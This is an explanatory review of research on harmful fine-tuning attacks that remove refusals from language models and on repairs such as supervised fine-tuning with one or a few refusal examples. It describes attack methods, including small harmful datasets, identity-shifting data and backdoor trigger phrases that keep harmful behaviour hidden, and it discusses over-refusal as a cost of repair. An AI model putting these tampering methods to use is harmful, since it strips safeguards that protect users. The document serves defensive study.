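# How well supervised fine-tuning and its alternatives restore refusal after harmful fine-tuning

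## Refusal, harmful fine-tuning and what counts as repair

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which a developer first sets by training the model to continue a very large amount of existing text. This training does not specifically teach the model to treat a request for malware differently from a request for a recipe. Developers therefore train it further to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and similar harms, usually in a sentence or two. *HyperSafe* (2026) lists the common methods: supervised fine-tuning on curated examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, Constitutional AI (where a written set of principles guides the training) and direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs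 of better and worse answers).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of these. The trainer collects examples, each with a system prompt *s* (the operator's standing instructions), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*, and adjusts the weights θ to make the target answers more probable. Written out token by token, the quantity that training drives down is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(a_{i,t} \mid s_i, u_i, a_{i,<t}\right)$$

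where *i* runs over the examples and *t* over the tokens of each answer. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. So training pushes the probability up, then does the same for the next token, given the ones before it.

The formula for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no term for harm, so whether the model learns to refuse harmful prompts or comply with them depends on whether the target answers are refusals or helpful instructions. This is why refusal is so easy to damage, and why more SFT is the obvious first repair to try.

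### How further training removes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on ten harmful examples, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. The share of answers given the worst harm grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat (80.3% with fifty examples). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The models had learned to comply with harmful requests beyond those in their training examples, which Qi and colleagues took to suggest that the safety training of the time made only fairly superficial changes.

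Those models are out of date, but the result has held up on newer ones. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples pushed the attack success rate of Google's Gemma-2-2B above 70% and had a similar effect on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that thirteen examples were enough for every model tested except Gemma2, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it learns a small low-rank change and leaves the original weights fixed. In the broadest test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models whose weights are public. Every model ended up giving substantively harmful answers while keeping at least nine tenths of its score on a general knowledge test. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights did no better in preliminary runs, so size alone does not protect a model, at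 least up to that scale.

Harmless training data can also weaken refusal, though much less predictably. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on a hundred harmless examples left attack success above 52% regardless of how the model had learned to refuse, even when the experimenters chose the examples that conflicted least with safety. Other recent results are milder. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited public fine-tunes of a small Llama model and found changes ranging from a 14-point loss to a 6-point gain on its safety scale. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that harmfulness generally rose during the first pass or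 two through harmless data and then fell, ending near its starting level in both of the 8-billion-parameter models tested. It seems fair to treat the loss of refusals as close to certain after deliberate harmful training, and as a risk to check case by case after ordinary training.

### Who can still act after the damage

Whether anyone can repair a damaged model depends on who holds it and what they want from it.

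In the setting described by the field's main survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a company fine-tunes its own safety-trained model on data that a customer uploads. The customer uses the resulting model over the internet without access to the weights, and so controls only the data. The company can filter the data, alter the training, or repair the finished model before serving it, and *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places the whole responsibility for safety on the company. Huang and colleagues say that providers do not usually consider another round of safety training at the end, because repeating it for every customer costs too much and may spoil the performance the customer wanted. These objections do not rule out a less expensive repair that preserves performance. *Antibody* (2026) supports a final repair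 step because other defences may work only under certain training settings, and a repair after training gives the provider more control over the model it serves.

A firm that adopts a model someone else has fine-tuned is in a weaker position. Han and Takahashi describe such a firm as having to decide whether to ship, withhold or patch the model, often without the recipe that produced it. The firm can repair the model only with the materials it has. In *SafeTune*, a software library for comparing repairs, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by what the user must supply. Patching the weights requires the damaged model and reference copies of an aligned and an unaligned model. Unlearning requires a set of harmful examples to forget and another of material to retain. Steering the model's internal activations while it answers leaves the weights unchanged, so it produces a wrapper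 around the damaged model rather than a repaired model. Retraining with a safety constraint requires the original fine-tuning data, so this firm usually can't use it.

Anyone can download and change a released open-weight model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe the defender as acting once, before release, while the attacker controls every update afterwards. The developer cannot repair a copy it does not hold, and an attacker who holds one wanted the damage and so won't repair it. Hossain and colleagues conclude that defences during and after fine-tuning are mainly for commercial services. That goes a little too far, because many damaged copies of open-weight models belong to people who never meant to weaken them and who, like the adopting firm, can repair what they have.

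### Before, during and after

Defences are usually sorted by when they act. Hardening comes before the harmful training. Vaccine, for example, teaches refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations, so that the refusals might survive later disturbance. Other defences act during the training, by mixing refusals into the customer's data or by keeping the weights close to their starting values. Re-alignment comes afterwards, on a model that has already lost its refusals. Huang and colleagues use these stages and add an earlier one, filtering harmful text out of the original training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides defences in nearly the same way, into pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning.

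Qi and colleagues mixed a hundred safety examples into a hundred harmful ones and got a harmfulness rate of 23.0%, against 91.8% without them. This result shows that refusals can prevent much of the damage when they are included in harmful fine-tuning. It doesn't show that they can repair a damaged model, because the model trained on both kinds of example from the first step and was never in the damaged state. Finding out whether the same hundred refusals would work afterwards requires a separate experiment.

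Published comparisons often disagree about whether a method hardens a model before fine-tuning, defends it during fine-tuning or repairs it afterwards, so a reader has to check each comparison. *HyperSafe* classifies Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster as defences during fine-tuning, while Huang and colleagues list all three as hardening. Huang and colleagues classify Safe LoRA, which projects a finished fine-tuning update onto a direction associated with safety, as a repair, while Han and Takahashi call it a defence during fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while something perturbs its activations, appears as a repair in the survey and as hardening in Hossain and colleagues' benchmark. Both of these last classifications may be right, since one can apply the same training to an intact or a damaged model.

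Results are rarely comparable, even within one stage. Seth and colleagues observe that repair papers typically differ in the damaged model, the implementation, the judge and the methods chosen for comparison. Huang and colleagues decline to say which kind of defence works best against which attack, for much the same reason. Li and colleagues tested methods from different stages under common conditions and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. So a claim that a method repairs a model better than SFT means little unless both clearly started from the same damaged model.

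### What the numbers measure

Four measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. The StrongREJECT score is the average of grades from 0 to 1, each based on how far an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. Utility is performance on harmless work, both on the task the model was fine-tuned for and on general benchmarks. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, that the model refuses because they look harmful.

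Suppose a tester puts ten harmful requests to a damaged model. It refuses two, gives six detailed answers graded 0.9 each and gives two vague answers graded 0.3 each. Its ASR is 80% and its mean StrongREJECT score is (6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.60. After a repair, it refuses nine of the requests and answers one in detail. The tester also tries ten harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and a hundred mathematics problems, and runs the same tests on a model that refuses everything.

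| | Damaged model | Repaired model | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT score | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Utility (mathematics) | 70% | 66% | 0% |

The useless model scores best on ASR alone. The repaired model has lost little mathematical ability but now refuses four in ten harmless requests, which many users would consider a bad trade. The damaged model's ASR also depends on how the judge classifies the two vague answers. A judge that counted them as harmless would put the ASR at 60%, even though the model itself had not changed.

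Judges that score whether an answer is harmful can disagree, and sometimes they are wrong. The judge is usually another language model, though some papers only search the answer for stock phrases. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions until it replied to harmful requests with a single character, and the safety classifier Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) compared a classifier's judgements with those of human readers. After harmless fine-tuning of a small multilingual model, the share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. Three native readers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written which answer, each found a rise too, but only about 40% to 75% as large. A gap of a few percentage points between two repairs is therefore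 very weak evidence if only one classifier scored them.

A model can give a harmless answer without refusing. Before any fine-tuning, Nikkumbh and colleagues' model refused 71.1% of the English attack prompts and the classifier flagged 6.9% of the answers, so at least 22% of the answers were neither refusals nor flagged. Instead of refusing, a model may redirect the user, answer a safer version of the question, or misunderstand it. Refusal rates can therefore overstate both the harm when they fall and the repair when they rise.

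An attacker also needs the model to remain useful. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the result that looked most harmful, one version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Such a model may comply with every request but give little practical help, so they count only attacks that lower the score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

### Four tests of a repair

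At a minimum, a repair must make the model refuse plainly worded harmful requests. The test requests have to be new, since a model could otherwise pass by memorising which questions to decline. Huang and colleagues therefore insist on separate examples for damaging the model, building the defence and testing it.

A stronger repair also holds when the prompt is in another language, comes with a different system prompt, uses the wording of a known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), or has a format that resembles the data that did the damage. Testing only plain requests can be badly misleading. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a hundred refusals and on a hundred harmful answers tied to a short trigger phrase. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests, not far from the original 1.8%, but 63.3% when the prompt included the trigger. Because they planted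 the trigger deliberately, the result shows that refusals can coexist with intact harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary repairs leave such behaviour behind. A milder form of the problem can arise without a planted trigger. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no rise in flagged English answers from the model whose Korean answers got worse, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

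The third test is whether the repair survives further training, since customers come back with more data and a firm that has patched a model may go on to adapt it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends re-testing safety after every such update, and notes that there is not yet a reliable way to certify that an aligned model will stay aligned through local fine-tuning. This test matters less for a company that keeps the weights and runs every training job itself, because it can repair the model again after each one. It is nearly the only test that matters for a repaired model that its owner then releases openly, because the next person to train it chooses the data and the length of training.

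The last test is how much a repair reduces utility and how much it increases over-refusal, and both figures are needed. A common measure of over-refusal is XSTest, which contrasts 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones with 200 unsafe prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance together in 21 models and found that the conclusions shifted with the benchmark and the judge, so one pair of numbers is not conclusive, though it is far better than a single number. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared two defences applied during training. Mixing in repeated copies of the model's own refusals limited the Korean rise better than SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step to avoid working against safety, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Which is better depends on what the model is for. An ASR near zero, reported without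 utility or over-refusal, is compatible with the last column of the table above.

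## What harmful fine-tuning changes inside the model

After harmful fine-tuning leads a model to answer requests for malware, its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a prompt) may no longer differ much between harmful and harmless requests. Alternatively, they may differ as clearly as before, but the difference no longer leads to a refusal. Both states produce the same refusal rate, but the second should be easier to repair because the model would not have to relearn which requests are harmful. The evidence mostly favours the second, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because models that never had any safety training separate the two kinds of request almost as well.

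### Recognising, starting and completing a refusal

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) splits refusal into three stages. The model first recognises a harmful request, meaning only that its activations differ from those for a harmless one and push it towards refusing. It then starts a refusal with a word such as "Sorry". Finally, it completes the refusal without adding harmful content later in the answer.

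In one study, researchers fine-tuned some copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of harmful answers and others on ten "identity-shifting" examples, which train a model to introduce itself as a wholly obedient assistant. Both kinds of examples raised the average harmfulness grade from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale, but they damaged the model internally in different ways.

Leong and colleagues tested whether the model still recognized harmful prompts by using probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether a prompt was harmful. After identity-shifting, the probes worked about as well as in the original model. After training on harmful answers, they still worked in the middle layers but much less well from about the nineteenth layer on. Both kinds of training also lowered the scores that determine how likely the model is to open with a refusal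 word, by 7.0 on average for harmful answers and 3.9 for identity-shifting. A fall of 7.0 cuts the odds of a refusal word relative to a word with an unchanged score about 1,100-fold, and a fall of 3.9 cuts them about 50-fold.

To test the last stage, the team supplied the opening of a refusal and let the damaged models continue. Even with openings of up to 50 tokens, the models produced unsafe text about half as often as they did with no opening, and the identity-shifted model did worse. Fine-tuning on harmful answers therefore disrupted all three stages, while identity-shifting damaged every stage except recognition. The result comes from one 2023 model, so it is better evidence that fine-tuning can damage some stages without others than of which stages it damages in current models.

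### What a frozen probe finds after harmless fine-tuning

A probe's result depends heavily on which token position it uses. A chat template adds a few tokens after the user's request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model has read the whole request by the request's last token, and it computes the first word of its answer at the template's last token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmful requests which a model accepts still cluster with other harmful requests at the request's last token, but with accepted requests at the template's last token.

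They also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm while altering the models' activations. Pushing the activations along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction, whose strength correlates with refusal, generally left the answer at "No".

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured both positions on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, 120 with LoRA and 18 by training all the weights. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 versions. General instruction datasets usually weakened refusal, while mathematics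 and medical exam questions mostly did not. However, one model, OLMo-2-13B, lost 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics problems.

Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each layer and position of each original model to distinguish 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. They then applied the same probes, without refitting, to every fine-tuned version's activations on 576 other requests. This tests whether the original probes still work after fine-tuning. A probe refitted to each version could detect whether a request was harmful even if fine-tuning had rearranged that information.

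They report two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC hardly moves when it is near 1, they also computed the distance between the two groups,

$$d' = \frac{m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

where *m* is a group's mean probe score and *s* the pooled standard deviation. Retention is *d′* in the fine-tuned version divided by *d′* in the original model.

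At the request's last token, AUROC was at least 0.9987 and retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the versions with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the rest. With the original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token in the weakened versions, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were, but the probe still usually scored harmful requests higher, with AUROC of at least 0.981.

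Compliance rose more in versions with lower retention at the template's last token, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all versions. Individual requests show the same pattern. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones 1, the requests that weakened models answered had a median of 0.39 at this token, and those they still refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's own last token, the answered ones were still at 0.95. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on the Alpaca dataset, one request for instructions on robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 at the template's last token, and the model answered it. After training on mathematics, the request stayed at 1.01 and the model refused.

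Several checks bear on how to read the main result. The table gives median retention.

| Readout | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe fitted afresh | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
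| Control: length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

A newly trained probe recovers part of the loss at the template's end, so some of the information has moved rather than disappeared. The length control shows that fine-tuning also disturbs information unrelated to safety at this token. But in all eight models, every weakened version scored lower on the harmfulness readout than every version that kept its refusals, while the length readout separated them this way in only two models. The near-perfect figures at the request depend partly on the harmful and harmless prompts coming from different collections. On unfamiliar prompts, shown in the row for other sources, even the original models' probes were weaker.

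These findings don't establish that the drift causes compliance. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The same activations also reveal whether a request is long, which doesn't mean that length decides refusal. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. They did find that retention at the template's last token had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect such an early drop if the drift helped to cause the compliance, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

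Most of the surviving distinction that the probe reads predates safety training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to three base models, which have had no safety training, and got AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944. Probes on the safety-trained models built from them reached 0.946 to 0.976. A repair can build on this distinction, as the original safety training did, but its survival doesn't show that any of that safety training is still intact.

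### Whether this carries over to deliberate harm

Four studies generally find that models still recognize harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning, though with less margin. Harmful data could well damage this recognition more than harmless data do, because they train the model directly against refusal, whereas harmless data weaken refusal as a side effect.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples until attack success reached 97% to 98%. New probes fitted to each damaged model still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers, but this doesn't show whether the original readout still worked. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal at the end of the request stayed largely unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. Leong and colleagues instead found a drop in the upper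 layers, but they measured at the end of the template, where Cao and colleagues also found that the readout shrank.

Lee and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained six models on a hundred harmful examples each and applied frozen probes at the template's last token. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, and the lowest value was below any that Cao and colleagues saw. The probes beat a classifier that only counted the words in the prompt, which scored about 0.84, in 67 of 72 measurements. But at the original threshold, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72. As after harmless training, the scores had mostly kept their order but shifted across the threshold. No one has yet tested a frozen probe at both positions across many deliberately damaged models, so the claim that recognition at the request survives harmful training rests on narrower evidence than the claim about harmless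 training.

Probes only read activations, so Lee and colleagues also intervened on them. They ran the intact and damaged models on the same text and, at every step of the answer, replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the intact model's. From a certain depth onwards, this restored refusal in all six models, while activations from a harmless prompt did not. The damaged upper layers can therefore still produce a refusal when given the right input. However, that input was the intact model's entire state at that layer, and restoring only its refusal direction recovered little refusal on Llama-3.1-8B.

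### Why so much depends on the first words

An older finding helps explain why refusal is so easily lost. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, along harmful answers. At each position *k* they computed

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

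where *x* is the request and *y* the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when both models give the same probabilities for the next token. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The team called this shallow alignment: safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

Changing the beginning of an answer is often enough to change whether the model refuses. When Qi, Panda and colleagues made the Llama-2-7B base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Harmful fine-tuning quickly changes the same first few tokens. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, with the largest shifts at the start of the answer. Attack success ended at 4.6% instead of 88.9% when the team kept the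 probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values during fine-tuning. This last experiment is the strongest of the three because the team changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the pattern. SFT raises a target token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. For the first word of a refusal, which may start at a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. After "I cannot", a base model already assigns high probability to the rest of the refusal, so training changes the later tokens less. The formal argument assumes that these later tokens are almost certain, but Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities of around 0.5, so the real effect must be much weaker than the theorem implies.

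The changes to the weights also look small. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied supervised safety training, direct preference optimisation and unlearning on synthetic data that paired tasks such as "design" with safe or unsafe objects. All three methods made minimal changes to the weights of the model's MLP layers (the blocks that transform each token's activations separately). These changes moved unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, the inputs that a matrix maps to zero, so the activations of safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. A small change is easy to undo and may be just as easy to make again, which would fit with how few examples can bring refusals back.

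Later work qualifies both accounts. Jain and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produce activations closer to those of safe inputs, so the model processes them as safe. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high, which a misplaced cluster cannot explain. Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but its own training spreads the change over a passage in which the model assesses the request before answering. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, keeps the divergence high throughout the answer on safety prompts and low on general ones. However, deeper safety training can still be undone. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model to return to refusing after up to a hundred harmful tokens, and deliberate harmful fine-tuning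 still broke it, though often with a lower attack success rate.

The shallow account fits least well at the third stage. If fine-tuning only removed the opening, a damaged model that did open with a refusal should continue refusing, as the base models did, but Leong and colleagues' models often didn't. Tian and colleagues found the same problem in a Qwen coding model after harmful training. The model still gave refusal openings a high probability, yet in 83 of 110 test requests it began to refuse and then supplied harmful content. It did so in 22 of the 32 requests where the probability of a refusal opening was above 0.9. A check that searches only the first sentence for "I cannot" would count all 22 responses as refusals.

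## Repair with ordinary supervised fine-tuning

Supervised repair trains a damaged model on complete refusals, so it acts on the end of a refusal as well as on the opening words. The trainer collects harmful requests, writes or generates a refusal for each, and continues training from the damaged weights with the same loss that did the damage. The trainer may also mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, in which case the loss has two parts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write it as

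$$L(\theta) = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell\left(x_i^{\text{harmful}}, y_i^{\text{refusal}}; \theta\right) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell\left(x_j^{\text{harmless}}, y_j^{\text{helpful}}; \theta\right)$$

where ℓ is the SFT loss on one example and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on refusals. At α = 1 the trainer uses refusals only, and nothing in the loss discourages the model from refusing everything. The trainer also chooses the number of refusals, the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. Published repairs range from one refusal to 40,000 training examples.

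### One refusal example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged several chat models with harmful fine-tuning and then trained each on a single refusal. The example paired a request for ways to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence answer that declined and told the user to follow security guidelines. Training ran for ten epochs, which with one example meant ten weight updates, and took a minute or two on a model with 7 billion weights.

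The example came from a search over 256 candidates for a refusal that would bring the model's answers to harmful requests close to those of the original model, while keeping its answers on the customer's task close to those of the fine-tuned model. The search therefore needs the original model, harmful prompts and task data. A company that runs a fine-tuning service has all of these, but one that adopts someone else's model may not.

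The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair, mostly for models damaged in different ways with about a hundred harmful examples. Before any damage, the rates were 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.6% for Mistral-7B and 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training that did the damage | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
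| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase (tested with the trigger) | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
| Answers that first refuse, then comply | 96.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 19.2% | 100% → 11.0% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

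Mistral still answered about one in six harmful requests after the repair, but it had refused poorly to begin with. Task performance barely changed. A Llama model trained on mathematics problems and a hundred harmful examples solved 84.7% of the test problems both before and after the repair. Adding more refusals noticeably lowered task performance and improved safety only slightly further.

Some single examples worked less well. Zhang and colleagues damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat until its attack success rate reached 95.2%, then repaired copies of it with one refusal each from different categories of harm. A refusal about illegal activity cut the rate to 0.6%, and one about privacy cut it to 1.2%. But a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%, one about personal financial advice at 15.2%, and those about hate speech and economic harm at 12.4% each. Three more general refusals each left the rate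 at 0.3% or less. Because each category had only one example, these differences could come from the wording as much as from the topic.

In another test, the search drew on a different dataset and selected the request "Tell me something bad" with an answer in which the assistant said it didn't understand the question, rather than refusing. Training on this pair also brought both Llama models to 0%. Ten updates on a short, unhelpful answer probably either restored refusals that the models could still produce or made the models less willing to answer in general. It seems unlikely that the pair taught them anything about harm.

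OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the test on GPT-4.1 used ten. The repair lowered attack success from 96.4% to 0% after harmful fine-tuning, and from 12.4% to 0% after fine-tuning on database queries. In the second case, the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 86.40 to 86.38.

After the repair, all three open models in the table had attack success rates below their original ones. This could be a sign of over-refusal, but Zhang and colleagues did not run an over-refusal benchmark on the repaired models. Scores on mathematics, MMLU and the open-ended questions of MT-Bench held steady, so the models do not refuse everything, but these tests contain few requests that look harmful. The team also did not test the repaired models against known jailbreaks or further harmful training. These gaps matter because harmful behaviour can survive a supervised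 repair on prompts that resemble the damaging data, and a repair can fail under a different chat template.

Another group got much weaker results from the single-example repair. Li, He and colleagues (2026) used it in *TRACE* as a baseline for their own method. They trained all the weights on harmful data for five epochs and had a safety classifier judge answers to requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table gives the share of answers judged safe.

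| Harmful training | Llama-3.1-8B, damaged | After repair | Qwen3.5-9B, damaged | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 18% | 100% | 3% | 36% |
| 500 examples | 10% | 67% | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples | 11% | 13% | 2% | 2% |

When the harmful examples were mixed with an ordinary task, the repaired models answered between 7% and 47% of the requests safely. The first Llama result agrees with Zhang and colleagues, but the last contradicts their report that the same model recovered completely after fine-tuning on a thousand harmful examples. Li and colleagues took their three sets of harmful examples from different datasets, so the content changed along with the amount. They also had an interest in showing that their own method was better. Even so, Zhang and colleagues were evidently wrong to conclude that one refusal repairs a model regardless of how it was damaged.

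### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain their result through the gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the weights. For one weight matrix, the gradient is itself a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and changes one pattern in the output. The singular value σ of a piece gives its size. The share of the gradient in its *k* largest pieces is

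$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

If a matrix has singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the largest piece accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of the sum of their squares. Each matrix could have thousands of pieces, but in the four open models the team analysed, the 20 largest pieces of the refusal gradient accounted for 86% to 95% of this sum. The main directions for one general refusal also overlapped strongly with those for the whole set of refusals, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Changing the weights along only the top 20 directions of each matrix restored most of the refusals, although the team's appendix reports near-complete recovery at 50 directions.

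A simplified case shows how one refusal could undo the damage from many harmful examples. Suppose a layer receives two signals, the first for harmful content and the second for ordinary question wording. The layer produces a score for refusing (top row) and a score for complying (bottom row).

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{damaged}} = W + 2\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

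For harmful content, represented by the input (1, 0), the original layer scores refusing at 3 and complying at 1. The damaged layer reverses these scores and complies. The damage is a single rank-one change to the weights. Training on one refusal to the same input raises the refusing score and lowers the complying score by equal amounts, so it moves the weights in the opposite direction to the damage. Once these updates have changed each score by 2, the original matrix is restored, and the layer refuses every request that carries the harmful signal, including requests it never trained on. The second column, for ordinary wording, stays the same throughout.

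Real models may work somewhat like this, but the evidence is weaker than the account suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that the main refusal directions are nearly opposite to the harmful ones, but they publish no measurement of this. They also don't compare refusals with other short texts. That comparison matters because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so any short training example, such as a recipe, gives a gradient of fairly low rank.

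*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares refusals with answers to science questions using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. Refusal therefore looks more concentrated than science question answering, although part of the gap could arise because refusals resemble each other more than science answers do.

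### What the convergence theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of updates a repair needs doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. Let *L* be the loss on the repair example and *L*\* its lowest possible value. The proof makes two assumptions. Near each step, a matrix *H* bounds the curvature of the loss, with a largest eigenvalue of at most ℓ and an effective rank (the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest) of at most *r*. The loss must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

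$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge \mu\left(L(\theta) - L^*\right)$$

which means that the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is above its minimum. If the step size η is at most 1/(ℓ*r*), each update then satisfies

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L^* \le (1-\mu\eta)\left(L(\theta_t) - L^*\right)$$

Getting within ε of the minimum therefore takes on the order of (*r*ℓ/μ) log((*L*(θ₀) − *L*\*)/ε) updates. If μη were 0.37, for example, ten updates would shrink the gap to the minimum about a hundredfold. This fits the finding that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs.

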